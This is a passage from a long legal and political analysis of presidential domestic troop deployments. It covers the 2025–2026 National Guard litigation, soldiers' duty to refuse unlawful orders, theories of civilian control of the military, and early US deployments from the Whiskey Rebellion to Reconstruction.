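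Justice Kavanaugh noted in his concurrence that the Supreme Court's order could lead presidents to use the regular military more often than the Guard. Goldsmith described two routes that the Court had left open. A president could send regular troops to protect federal buildings and staff on his inherent authority alone, or he could invoke the Insurrection Act, which supplies the express authority that the majority had found missing. Goldsmith feared that the defeat might give the administration "cover" to do so.

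The worry that the Court's order will push a president toward using regular troops or the Insurrection Act is reasonable, but both options already existed. Trump had already sent 700 Marines to Los Angeles alongside the Guard, and he could have invoked the Insurrection Act at any time. The order removed an alternative that carried less political risk and required no proclamation or mention of insurrection. The greater political risk of the remaining options may deter a president. If it doesn't, the governor is in a weaker position than before, because he can't object that the president has taken his troops if the president sends Marines, and he would have to base his lawsuit on what the Marines do.

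### The Ninth Circuit's second ruling

By autumn 2026 the administration wanted to drop its appeal in the California case. Courts usually allow that, but the panel refused. According to RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), the majority worried that a party could abandon an appeal to avoid a binding precedent and then make the same arguments again.

On 23 October Sung and Miller, both of whom had sided with the president in June 2025, ruled against him. They followed the Supreme Court on the third clause and went further than it had on the second, defining a rebellion as a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole. The violence in Los Angeles was sporadic and fell far short of that. They held that Trump's contrary claim was outside even the "range of honest judgment" that the court allows a president. They also found that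 he had intruded on Congress's power to call out the militia and on California's rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government. Bennett dissented, arguing that the court should not have ruled once the government wanted to withdraw, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*.

Even this was not a final judgment, because the judges were reviewing a preliminary injunction. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, noted that the ruling had little immediate effect. But it matters for future call-ups under section 12406, which district judges in the nine western states can now block without first defining "rebellion".

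### When the governor agrees

None of this protects a city whose governor wants the troops there. Minutes after the Supreme Court's order, Governor Jeff Landry of Louisiana announced that he would send hundreds of Guard members into New Orleans.

Guard deployments that a governor supports are hard to challenge, as a case in Memphis shows. In September 2025 Trump set up a crime task force in the city, and Tennessee Governor Bill Lee supplied Guard members in Title 32 status. They could patrol and support the police but not make arrests or searches. Seven local and state officials, including the county mayor, sued Lee under Tennessee law. The state's constitution allows the governor to call out the militia only in a rebellion or invasion, and only if the legislature declares that public safety requires it. The judge, Patricia Moskal, found no rebellion or invasion in Memphis, and no written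 order from Lee activating the troops. In November she granted an injunction but suspended it while the state appealed, so the Guard stayed.

The Tennessee Court of Appeals reversed Moskal's ruling on 28 April 2026 without deciding whether the deployment was lawful. *Mayor Lee Harris et al. v. Governor Bill Lee et al* (2026), written by Judge Andy Bennett, held that none of the seven plaintiffs had standing, the kind of personal and concrete injury that entitles someone to sue. The legislators' lost chance to vote was an injury to their legislatures, which had not authorised them to sue. The extra costs fell on the county, and the mayor was not suing on its behalf. Two of the legislators had also tried to sue as taxpayers, but Moskal had found no proof that the state was spending its own money. The federal government pays for Title 32 duty, which made the deployment cheap for Tennessee but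 also harder to challenge in court.

The officials warned that on this reasoning nobody could object if a governor sent "tanks down Beale Street". The judges replied that other plaintiffs might have standing. These could include a county suing in its own name or a legislature that voted to sue. But either body would need a majority willing to challenge the governor. The legality of the Memphis mission remains undecided.

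A willing governor can also supply troops for use in other states. Texas's governor supported federalising his Guard members for duty in Illinois. Pritzker had no authority over them and could only go to court. Perry's order covered them because it barred the deployment of any federalised Guard troops in Illinois. If they had come in Title 32 status, under the command of Texas's governor, section 12406 would not have applied. Illinois would then have had to argue that one state may not send soldiers into another over its objection.

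### The District of Columbia

The president commands the District of Columbia's Guard, so no governor could object when Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington in August 2025. He deployed that Guard with Title 32 units from willing states. By December, 11 Republican-led states had units there, according to Straight Arrow News' *Court allows Trump's DC National Guard deployment as legal challenges continue*. The District's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued, arguing that local law lets the president call out the Guard only for a "tumult, riot, mob" or similar violence, and that the soldiers were doing police work.

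On 20 November District Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the president could use the Guard in Washington to protect federal functions and property, but could not use it to fight crime as he saw fit or bring in troops from other states for that purpose. A unanimous appeals panel suspended her order on 17 December. The judges thought Trump might well prove to have "a unique power" to mobilise the Guard in a federal district, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's National Guard deployment in Washington can continue for now* (2025). They did not decide whether the soldiers were illegally enforcing the law or, as Gathright's *Appeals court hands Trump a win over D.C. National Guard deployment* notes, whether the out-of-state units were improperly under federal command. Their reasoning depends on the District not being a sovereign state, so it offers little support for sending one state's Guard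 into another that objects.

A different panel heard the full appeal on 14 October 2026. Its judges opened by asking whether the president's power over the Guard in Washington had any limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). Fox 5 DC's *Appeals court weighs President Trump's power to deploy National Guard in DC* reported that they were also sceptical of Schwalb's claim that the president lacked authority. The government warned that a ruling for the District could hamper the Guard's work at inaugurations and in natural disasters. The panel had issued no decision by the start of December. Nearly 3,000 soldiers were in the city at the time of the hearing, and the administration had extended the mission through January 2029.

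Before the midterm elections, Guard members stood next to ballot drop boxes in Washington, D.C. The D.C. Board of Elections asked them to stay at least 50 feet away. In a state, the governor could have ordered Guard members under his command to keep that distance.

### What an objecting governor adds

When the president takes control of a state's National Guard troops, the governor loses command of them, and federal courts have been willing to hear governors' challenges on that ground. The Memphis officials could not show a comparable injury. Even the District of Columbia, which got a hearing, failed to convince the first appeals panel that it was suffering any continuing harm to its legal interests.

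Lawsuits could also delay a deployment. Perry's order kept the Guard from deploying in Chicago while immigration agents moved on to other cities and tensions there eased. In Los Angeles, the appeals judges let the president keep control of the soldiers while the case continued, and they remained under his control for more than six months. The outcome depended heavily on which judges heard the first appeal.

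A governor's most underrated power may be the ability to dispute the president's description of a city, both in court and in public, using police commanders, arrest records and state lawyers. Judge Perry could reject the federal account partly because local police had given her a different one. Arrest records could also help a military lawyer who doubts Washington's account.

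## The legal duty to refuse an unlawful order

A governor can wait months for a court to rule on a deployment, but a soldier must obey or refuse an order at once. A court-martial may try him for disobedience if he refuses, or for what he did if he obeys and the order was unlawful. Different rules apply in the two trials, and they protect him unequally.

### If the soldier refuses

Articles 90 and 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice make it a crime to disobey a lawful order. Article 90 punishes willful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer with up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in wartime. Article 92 covers other orders and regulations. A soldier who proves that the order was unlawful is acquitted under either article.

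The duty to refuse an unlawful order is hard to carry out. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not cover a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. The military judge, not the panel of service members that acts as the jury, decides whether the order was lawful, long after the soldier has refused it. If the judge finds the order lawful, the soldier's sincere belief that it was unlawful is generally not a defense. Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* cites the case of a service member named Kisala, who refused an anthrax vaccination and received thirty days' confinement, demotion to the lowest grade and a bad-conduct discharge.

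The leading case on disputed deployments is *United States v. New*. In 1995 the Army ordered Specialist Michael New, a medic, to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia. He reported in his ordinary uniform and argued that the insignia were unauthorised and that the president had sent troops to Macedonia without the congressional approval required by statute. A court-martial convicted him under Article 92 and gave him a bad-conduct discharge. In 2001 the highest military appeals court upheld the conviction. It treated the legality of the deployment as a political question, one that judges leave to the president and Congress, so New never got a ruling on his main objection.

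### If the soldier obeys

A soldier tried for carrying out an unlawful order can plead that he was following orders, but that defence fails if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

The classic case is that of Lieutenant William Calley, whose company killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in March 1968. Calley said his captain had ordered the killings, but the captain denied it. A court-martial convicted Calley of murdering 22 people. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the "ordinary sense" test was too strict, and that a soldier should lose the defence of obeying orders only if someone of "the commonest understanding" would have seen that the order was illegal. In 1973 the appeals court held that the wording made no difference, because anyone would know that he must not kill infants and unresisting captives.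 One judge dissented in favour of the more lenient test. Because the order Calley described was so obviously illegal, the case gives little guidance on orders whose legality an ordinary person might find unclear.

The rule about actual knowledge disadvantages soldiers who know the law well. For example, a sergeant who has studied the Posse Comitatus Act could lose a defence that is still available to the rest of his squad.

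The duty to refuse covers only some unlawful orders. In the case of Yolanda Huet-Vaughn, an Army doctor who refused to serve in the 1991 Gulf War, the military's highest court limited the duty to orders that require "a positive act that constitutes a crime" and are unlawful beyond rational doubt. If an order is unlawful but not obviously so, a soldier may refuse it and hope that a judge agrees, or obey it and rely on the defence of obedience to orders.

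### Three orders at home

If a captain orders his platoon to fire on unarmed marchers who are threatening nobody, a soldier who refuses is in little legal danger, because the inference that orders are lawful does not cover an order to commit murder. A soldier who fires can be convicted of murder despite the order, as Calley was. Invoking the Insurrection Act would not change this. The facts may be less clear to a soldier at the back who hears a bang and is told that the crowd is shooting. If he fires, the court will ask what he honestly and reasonably believed.

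Suppose the president has not invoked the Act, and a lieutenant orders soldiers to hold forty people from the march in a car park overnight while someone checks their papers. Detention is a use of compulsory power, so the order is probably unlawful. But the lieutenant says the detainees threatened a federal building nearby, and the government claims a power to protect such buildings. A soldier who refuses is guilty of disobedience if a judge later accepts that claim. If he obeys and the judge rejects it, prosecutors could charge him with unlawful detention. His defence that he was following orders would probably succeed, unless the lieutenant had admitted that they had no authority or the soldiers had beaten the detainees.

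The last order is to guard a federal office in Los Angeles in July 2025, while California is challenging the deployment in court. Guarding a building is not a crime, so a soldier who obeyed faced almost no legal risk. If he refused and was court-martialed, *New* suggests that the military judge would not consider whether the president had lawfully called up the Guard. The Ninth Circuit held in October 2026 that the president had not. A soldier convicted before that ruling could have argued on appeal that he had never lawfully come under federal command, but he might already have served his sentence.

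The detention order is the most dangerous for a soldier because he could be prosecuted whether he obeys or refuses. Refusing is riskier, though, because he could be charged immediately, whereas he would be punished for obeying only if a court ruled against the government, a prosecutor pursued the case and his defence failed. A soldier who cared only about staying out of prison would refuse to shoot the marchers and obey the other two orders. The law is therefore a much better check on atrocities than on orders by which a president might misuse troops without bloodshed.

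### Legal advice and promised immunity

A soldier unsure about the car park order might ask a judge advocate. The advice could help him choose more wisely, but it would not make his choice legally safe. According to the Manual's commentary, a lawyer's advice that an act is legal is not in itself a defence, though reliance on a pronouncement by an authorised official or agency sometimes is. If the judge advocate says the order is unlawful, the soldier has knowledge that could defeat a defence of obedience to orders.

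An opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, gives much stronger protection. Under the doctrine of entrapment by estoppel, prosecuting someone who reasonably relied on official advice that his conduct was lawful would violate due process. Such an opinion, which a former CIA general counsel called a "golden shield", can in effect grant immunity in advance, as Wendel explains in *Golden Shields*.

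The Trump administration obtained a memo from the Office of Legal Counsel for its attacks on boats it suspects of smuggling drugs. Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the memo's release, gives the dates. President Trump authorised force against "foreign criminal groups" on 25 July 2025, and Defense Secretary Hegseth issued the order for lethal strikes on 5 August. The strikes began on 2 September, and the Office issued its memo three days later. By the end of September 2026, the military had carried out 70 strikes and killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'*.

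The memo is secret, but members of Congress have read it and reporters have described it. According to The New Republic's *Trump Boat Bombings Darken as Secret Memo Reveals Holes in Legal Case*, it argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and its key evidence is the White House's own declarations of one. In Reuters' *DOJ drafts legal opinion backing immunity for US troops involved in boat* (2025), three sources said the department's legal justification makes clear that the personnel involved are immune from prosecution.

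Many lawyers reject the Justice Department's conclusion that the boat strikes are legal. Marty Lederman, whose brief shaped the Supreme Court's Chicago ruling, believes the strikes violate the murder provisions of both civilian and military law, according to Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield*. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept (2025) that they were "manifestly unlawful", and the outlet's sources said senior government attorneys had raised doubts long before the first strike. If Ingber is right, the troops had a duty to refuse. But the test depends on what an ordinary person would know, and an ordinary sailor who hears that the Justice Department has approved a mission will probably assume it is legal. An opinion can thus make an order look less manifestly unlawful without changing the act. It also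 makes refusal riskier, because the administration can call the order lawful and insist on obedience.

The memo's legal protection is incomplete. The crews who carried out the first strike could not have relied on it, because it was written three days later, though they may have had earlier advice. The government has told the court that the memo has not circulated meaningfully beyond the president's inner circle. That claim helps the government keep the memo secret, but it could make it harder for a pilot to say he relied on the memo's reasoning. Judge Engelmayer also found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy" for the strikes (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo*, 2026). On 27 October he gave the government fourteen days to tell him, in confidence, who had consulted the memo, when and why (ABC Color,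 *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe que justifica*, 2026). In early December he was still weighing the claim of presidential privilege (CBS News, *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*).

Soldiers deployed at home would have another reason for caution, because a president can pardon federal crimes, including court-martial convictions, but not state crimes. If soldiers shot marchers in Chicago, Illinois could charge them with murder. They could argue that federal law authorised what they did, but a judge would not have to accept the Justice Department's view that it did.

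How much to trust these opinions also depends on how lawyers write them. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, criticised a different opinion, issued in December 2025 on a proposed military operation, and argued that lawyers motivated to "get to yes" tend to produce poor work. Huber, a retired Army Reserve colonel, wrote that a lawyer's reassurance does not erase the duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. But before judging the officers involved in the boat strikes, he wanted to know whether they had been given accurate facts, honest advice and a real chance to refuse.

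### The lawmakers' video

In November 2025, six Democratic lawmakers who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a 90-second video urging troops to disobey illegal orders. They were Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly and Representatives Jason Crow, Chris Deluzio, Maggie Goodlander and Chrissy Houlahan. The strikes and the Guard deployments were in dispute at the time. The lawmakers warned of threats to the Constitution "from right here at home" but did not specify any orders.

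Trump accused them of sedition "punishable by DEATH", OPB reported in *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment for call to resist* (2026). Federal prosecutors sought an indictment, but a Washington grand jury declined to approve one on 10 February 2026.

The Pentagon pursued Kelly, a retired Navy captain, separately. Hegseth said Kelly was the only one of the six who had formally retired from the military and so remained under its jurisdiction, according to Fox News' *Federal judge blocks Pentagon from demoting Mark Kelly over controversial military video*. On 5 January Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could have cut his retired rank and pension. The censure letter said Kelly had "undermined the chain of command" and "counseled disobedience", as Rizzo reported in *Judge halts Hegseth’s bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*. Kelly sued a week later.

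The administration has a serious point about discipline. Armies depend on soldiers obeying quickly, and the inference of lawfulness exists partly so that soldiers do not each judge the legality of every order. The video mentioned neither the inference nor the penalty for a mistaken refusal, and a young soldier could have concluded that he was free to disobey any order he thought illegal. A senator's words also carry unusual weight. Judge Karen Henderson, who sat on the appeal, noted that Kelly had a "bully pulpit" and suggested that he was more likely to undermine the military than a veteran speaking at an American Legion meeting, according to Courthouse News. The Justice Department argued that retirees, like serving troops, have weaker speech rights than other citizens.

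District Judge Richard Leon rejected that argument on 12 February. He found that no court had ever applied the limits on the speech of active-duty service members to retirees, and he barred the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while the lawsuit continued. At a hearing nine days earlier, the government's lawyer had acknowledged that he could find no other case of a retiree being punished for his statements, according to Cronkite News (2026).

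The Pentagon appealed on 24 February. At the hearing on 7 May, two of the three judges sounded sceptical of its case. Judge Nina Pillard said that the Naval Academy at Annapolis teaches the same thing to every cadet, as Cole (2026) reported in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly*. The appeal was still pending in mid-September, according to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026), and there appears to have been no ruling since.

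The video stated the law correctly but left out the part that matters most to a soldier in doubt. That omission is a much better reason for a public rebuttal, or clearer guidance to the troops, than for a demotion. Leon's reasoning depends on Kelly being retired, so it doesn't protect a serving captain who repeats the same words to her company. She may reasonably conclude from Kelly's case that she should keep quiet.

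### The Orders Project

Service members who doubt an order can get confidential advice through the Orders Project, which puts them in touch with experienced attorneys, some of them former judge advocates. The National Institute of Military Justice, a non-profit group, created the project, and Whistleblower Aid now runs it. A service member sends an email, a staff member reviews the case, and an approved attorney may then take it on. The project also publishes a sourcebook for lawyers who advise troops.

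An outside lawyer does not depend on the commander for promotion, and attorney-client privilege protects the conversation. This helps a Guard member who has a few days' notice of a deployment, but it comes too late for a soldier already on the scene. A civilian attorney also cannot assess a secret memo he has not read. The project calls itself non-partisan, though its founding organisation has filed a brief in support of Kelly.

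### Ghiotto's final check

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a rival would be immune.

Ghiotto, a law professor and a fellow of the institute that founded the Orders Project, builds his article on her example. The president's immunity does not make the order lawful, so the SEALs would still have to refuse it. Ghiotto concludes that the military should be the final check on an immune president but doubts that it could be. In his scenario, a president who has lost an election invokes the Insurrection Act against protesters and blames his opponent for the insurgency. Claiming constitutional or statutory authority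 gives the order a "gloss of lawfulness". Officers who are not lawyers face ruin if they wrongly refuse, and Ghiotto thinks judge advocates are also poorly suited to decide whether such orders are lawful. He fears that the military might become "the vanguard of a presidential coup".

Assassination is probably the wrong example for this argument. An order to kill a presidential candidate is about as close to My Lai as a domestic order can get, and a memo would have to persuade sailors who had seen the victim on television. The boat strikes show that troops will kill people the government has labelled terrorists, but those people were strangers at sea, and the legal theory at least resembled the one behind earlier campaigns against terrorist groups. Ghiotto's fear is better founded for the more routine tasks in a coup, such as guarding a building where officials are counting ballots or holding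 a legislator "for her own safety". Those orders resemble the earlier examples of the building and the car park, where obeying is legally safer than refusing.

The military does not check orders that are lawful but harmful, and other checks on a president remain. Congress can impeach a president, courts can free detainees, and prosecutors can charge subordinates who have no immunity of their own, though these checks usually operate only after the harm is done.

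Ghiotto's remedies include better constitutional training, more independent judge advocates and legislation to remove the appearance of lawfulness from unlawful orders. Independent lawyers would help most when an order's lawfulness is in doubt, because good advice can then change what a commander does. Congress could alter soldiers' incentives more directly by protecting anyone who refuses an order on a reasonable but mistaken belief that it is unlawful. The drawback is that some soldiers would disobey lawful orders without punishment.

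## Theories of civilian control and what they say about refusal

Political scientists and sociologists have argued since the 1950s about why soldiers obey civilians, and whether they should obey even when a lawful order will weaken constitutional government. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the underlying problem as a country wanting a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask, but subordinate enough to do only what they authorise.

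Suppose small crowds block the entrance to a federal courthouse in a city that votes heavily against the president. He invokes the Insurrection Act and orders 3,000 soldiers to patrol the city centre, but stay away from polling places, until an election two months away. The crowds give up after a week, but the patrols continue. Every court that hears a challenge upholds the order. Nobody gets hurt, but opposition rallies shrink and some campaign volunteers stay home. The general in command accepts that the order is lawful but thinks it is making the election less free.

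### Huntington's bargain

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) has done more than any other book to shape how American officers think about this problem. In *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), the political scientist Risa Brooks quotes a former head of the Army War College as saying that soldiers have grown up on Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants.

Under what Huntington called objective civilian control, civilians decide policy, including when to go to war, and leave officers to run military operations. This autonomy lets officers concentrate on mastering the "management of violence" and develop into a profession with its own expertise and sense of responsibility. They come to see politics as outside their job and stay neutral between parties. A neutral officer corps will serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state"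 (quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*). In effect, civilians give officers autonomy in return for obedience, and the country gets a military that fights well but has little political power.

Huntington allowed a few exceptions to the duty to obey. An officer may disobey a "militarily absurd" order, but only if it falls strictly within the military realm and has no political implications. He may also disobey a civilian who knowingly acts illegally. Private conscience can justify disobedience only in rare and extreme cases, and an officer who thinks a policy disastrous must still carry it out.

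None of this helps the general, because the courts have upheld his order and a patrol of an opposition city before an election obviously has political implications. Huntington would have him give his advice and then obey. The duty to obey depends on the president having legitimate authority, but objective control offers no way to tell whether a president who stays within the law is losing that legitimacy. It also offers little guidance to the sergeant on patrol, because Huntington counted only officers as members of the profession.

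Huntington's definitions are also circular. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's later work, notes that he defines civilian control by military professionalism, and then defines professionalism partly as willing submission to civilians. The circularity disappears if officers submit in exchange for autonomy, but civilians can then break that bargain, for example by choosing senior military lawyers for their loyalty. By Huntington's reasoning, such interference will make officers less professional and less neutral, but it doesn't release them from obedience.

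### Janowitz and Cohen

The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that officers could or should live apart from politics. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960) he argued that the line between war and peace was blurring and that armies were turning into "constabulary forces". Officers would therefore need to understand politics and absorb many of the values of the society they served, though they should still avoid partisan activity. He relied on education and a code of military honour to keep them loyal to civilians.

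An officer educated as Janowitz proposed might notice sooner than Huntington's specialist that the patrols are keeping people away from rallies. He could warn the president, or keep armed soldiers away from a square where a candidate is due to speak. But shared values restrain an army only if the society agrees on them. The country may be evenly split between people who think the patrols are intimidating voters and people who are glad to see order restored, and soldiers come from both groups.

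Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) criticised Huntington's objective control, calling it the "normal theory" of civil-military relations, and argued that political leaders who intruded into military operations had often improved them. On this view, a president may question his generals about tactics as well as strategy, and overrule them on both. That is sound advice when the generals are wrong about a war, but in the occupied city it removes a modest protection. Huntington would leave the general to decide whether his soldiers carry rifles or shields, while Cohen's argument lets the president insist on rifles.

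### Feaver's calculation

Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) relies less on officers' professional identity and adapts the principal-agent model from economics, in which an employer (the principal) depends on a worker (the agent) whom he cannot watch all the time. Civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue something else, even if they pursue it energetically. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* counts open disobedience, foot-dragging and hostile leaks to the press as shirking.

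An officer deciding whether to shirk considers how likely civilians are to notice and how likely they are to punish him if they do. In symbols, he complies if

g < p × q × c

where g is what he gains by shirking instead of working, p is the probability of detection, q is the probability of punishment after detection, and c is the cost of the punishment to him.

Suppose the general is thinking of taking six weeks to start the patrols and blaming a shortage of transport. By his own reckoning, the delay would benefit him by 10 points and being removed would harm him by 40. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon will see through the excuse and, if it does, a 40% chance that it will remove him. The expected punishment is 0.5 × 0.4 × 40, or 8 points, which is less than the benefit, so he delays. If the defense secretary has just dismissed several other generals, he may raise his estimate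 of the chance of removal, if he is caught, to 80%. The expected punishment is then 16 points, so he starts the patrols on time.

The calculation would work the same way for an order to shoot peaceful marchers. The model predicts that the officer will obey if the expected punishment for disobedience is high enough. The nature of the order matters only if it changes his motives, for instance if shame or fear of a later murder trial makes disobedience more attractive. Because the inequality only helps predict behavior, it cannot show whether the officer should obey.

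Feaver uses democratic theory to argue what the general ought to do. Civilians answer to the voters and so "have the right to be wrong". According to a passage quoted in *Agency Theory*, officers may advise strenuously against foolish adventures, but "foolish working" serves the republic better than "enlightened shirking". On this view, the general should object and then start the patrols on time.

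This argument is much stronger for a foolish war than for the patrols. Voters can remove a president who starts a bad war, which is why the mistake is his to make. If the patrols make the election less free, they weaken the accountability that gives the president the right to be wrong. A supporter of Feaver can reply that the general may have misjudged the patrols' effect and was not elected to decide how free an election is. This is a good reason to distrust the general's judgment, but it doesn't show that the patrols are harmless.

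### Public support for deferring to officers

Insubordinate generals don't always lose their jobs. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, studied two cases in which they had little doubt that a general was insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. Colin Powell blocked President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly but remained chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

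Krebs, Ralston and Rapport (2021) point out in *No Right to Be Wrong* that disciplining officers is politically riskier for civilian leaders if the public doesn't believe in civilian supremacy. In June 2019 they asked 1,921 Americans whose judgment should prevail if a president and his senior officers disagreed about a military mission. Nearly 40% said the president should approve a mission his officers supported even if he thought it was not worthwhile, and more than half said he should reject a mission they opposed even if he thought it was worthwhile. And 56% agreed that senior officers should publicly advocate the military operations and policies they favoured.

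The answers depended heavily on party. With Donald Trump in office, 58% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents wanted the officers' objections to prevail, compared with 40% of their Republican counterparts. The researchers also repeated a question from 2013, when Barack Obama was president. Among Republicans, the share who wanted a wartime president to basically follow his generals' advice fell from 34% to 11%, while among Democrats it rose from 9% to 28%.

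Democrats may have been responding to what they saw as a threat to democracy, not just to a president from the other party. Krebs, Ralston and Rapport doubt this, partly because it can't explain why Republicans moved in the opposite direction. Their objection isn't conclusive, since one party could have moved out of loyalty and the other out of principle. The survey is also limited as evidence on refusal because it used an online sample matched to census figures, and its questions covered military missions in general, not patrols in American cities or officers disobeying orders.

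A general who defied an unpopular president would probably have a lot of public sympathy. In Feaver's terms, that sympathy lowers the chance of punishment and so makes defiance more likely, whether the officer is blocking an elected president's policy, as Powell was, or trying to protect an election.

### Brooks on the apolitical officer

Brooks argues that Huntington's ideal leaves officers badly prepared for a president who wants to use them politically. Officers who learn that professionals are apolitical by definition may assume that nothing they do is political as long as they have no partisan motive. They then get little practice in judging the political effects of their actions.

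She describes three poor ways officers respond to politicians who try to exploit the military. Some keep silent because contradicting a president could influence a partisan debate. Others comply with any request because they equate neutrality with deference. A third group quietly delays a policy or distorts its advice, which may protect the military's interests but hides the officers' resistance from the public.

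In 2019, White House staff asked the Navy to keep the USS *John S. McCain* out of view during a visit by Trump to Japan. The ship shared its name with Senator John McCain, who had been one of Trump's most prominent Republican critics. Observers saw a tarpaulin over the name, although the Navy disputed that it had complied with the request. An officer who considered only whether he could legally hang a tarpaulin would have overlooked the request's political purpose.

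The general faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. If he starts the patrols promptly and says nothing, the public may conclude that the Army supports the president's campaign. If he invents a transport shortage, he deceives the civilians he works for. Resigning in public is also political, and Brooks warns that it can stir up opposition and restrict choices that belong to elected leaders. She calls for a new framework of military professionalism, but she explains why officers handle such orders badly much better than she explains what they should do.

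### Refusing, or objecting on the record

In *Breaking Ranks* (2010), Andrew Milburn would allow the general to refuse. He argues that a military officer has moral autonomy and must disobey an order that is likely to harm the nation, the military or his subordinates, unless its likely benefits clearly outweigh the harm. He regards this as an important check on policy. But Powell could have used this rule against Clinton's plan if he believed the plan would harm the military. Another officer could use the rule to keep fighting a war the president had decided to end.

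Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben have warned of this danger, that officers are increasingly willing to pick and choose among lawful orders. Carrie Lee, who also writes on civil-military relations, worries about the opposite danger. She argues that professional duty doesn't tell officers what to do if courts or government lawyers may declare an order lawful even though it could undermine democracy. Both warnings apply to the patrols. The general has no authority to stop them, and his professional duty gives him no good reason to think that carrying them out is harmless.

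In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Kurt Shulkitas (2026) cites both arguments and proposes an option between silence and refusal for officers with a credible concern about "constitutional corrosion". The term means using lawful powers to disable or bypass an institution's independent constitutional role, or to turn loyalty to a constitutional office into loyalty to a person or party. It does not cover a president who merely wins a dispute with Congress. The officer would put the concern in writing to his commander and send a copy to an inspector general, who investigates complaints within the department. The commander would still decide, and the order would go ahead unless he or someone above him changed it.

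Shulkitas calls this duty "deliberative friction". He reasons that a single officer usually sees only part of what is happening, and that institutions with a wider view could look for a pattern in written records. The general might report that the crowds left the courthouse after a week and that rallies have shrunk since the patrols began. If commanders in four other opposition cities sent similar reports, Congress would have grounds to ask why the troops were still there. Federal law already protects lawful communications with Congress and inspectors general, and Shulkitas wants a formal process for handling and keeping the objections.

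This is the most practical of the proposals for lawful but harmful orders. Unlike an officer who secretly delays, one who follows it tells civilians what he thinks and leaves them in charge. If he is wrong, his objection does little harm, because the mission continues. Shulkitas tests his rule on an officer whose objection turns out to be mistaken.

A general's written objection to his commander and the Pentagon's inspector general is a weak check on a determined president. If a general objected to patrols ordered before an election, they would continue through election day unless someone with authority acted on his reports, and the president can dismiss the inspector general. The general could also lose his next promotion for signing the objection, and a complaint about reprisals might take years to resolve. The objection could become political as well. If it leaked a week before the vote,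 the president's opponents would quote it in their advertisements, even if the general had meant only his commander and the inspector general to read it.

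## Domestic deployments before 2020 and why force was restrained

Both an officer who objects to a domestic deployment and the president who orders it can cite two centuries of precedent. By the Brennan Center's count, presidents invoked the Insurrection Act or its forerunners in about 30 crises between 1794 and 1992. The count omits some well-known deployments because governors have often sent out their own militia or National Guard and presidents have sometimes used troops without invoking the Act.

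*The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1877–1945* (Laurie and Cole 1997), an official Army history, makes the Army's restraint a major theme. Regular troops killed few civilians in the best-known deployments, and state troops have a worse record. But deaths are an incomplete measure of the Army's conduct, because soldiers can do serious political damage without shooting anybody.

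### From the Whiskey Rebellion to the Bonus Army

In the summer of 1794, rebels in western Pennsylvania who opposed a federal tax on whiskey burned down a tax inspector's house. Supreme Court Justice James Wilson certified, as the law then required, that the courts and marshals could not suppress the rebellion. President Washington ordered the rebels to disperse, sent commissioners to negotiate, and called up nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The rebellion collapsed without a battle before the militia arrived, but soldiers on the march killed two civilians, one by accident. Washington reminded the troops that they had come to support the laws and must not break them.

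President Grant used soldiers against the Ku Klux Klan under the 1871 law that is now section 253. In October 1871 he suspended habeas corpus in nine South Carolina counties, and cavalry helped federal marshals arrest hundreds of suspected Klansmen. Many others surrendered or fled, so the soldiers did little fighting. They protected Black citizens whom local sheriffs and juries had failed to protect. But in January 1875, soldiers in New Orleans entered the Louisiana legislature and, at the Republican governor's request, removed five Democrats whose seats were in dispute. The removal was bloodless but still one of the most alarming uses of federal troops in the period.

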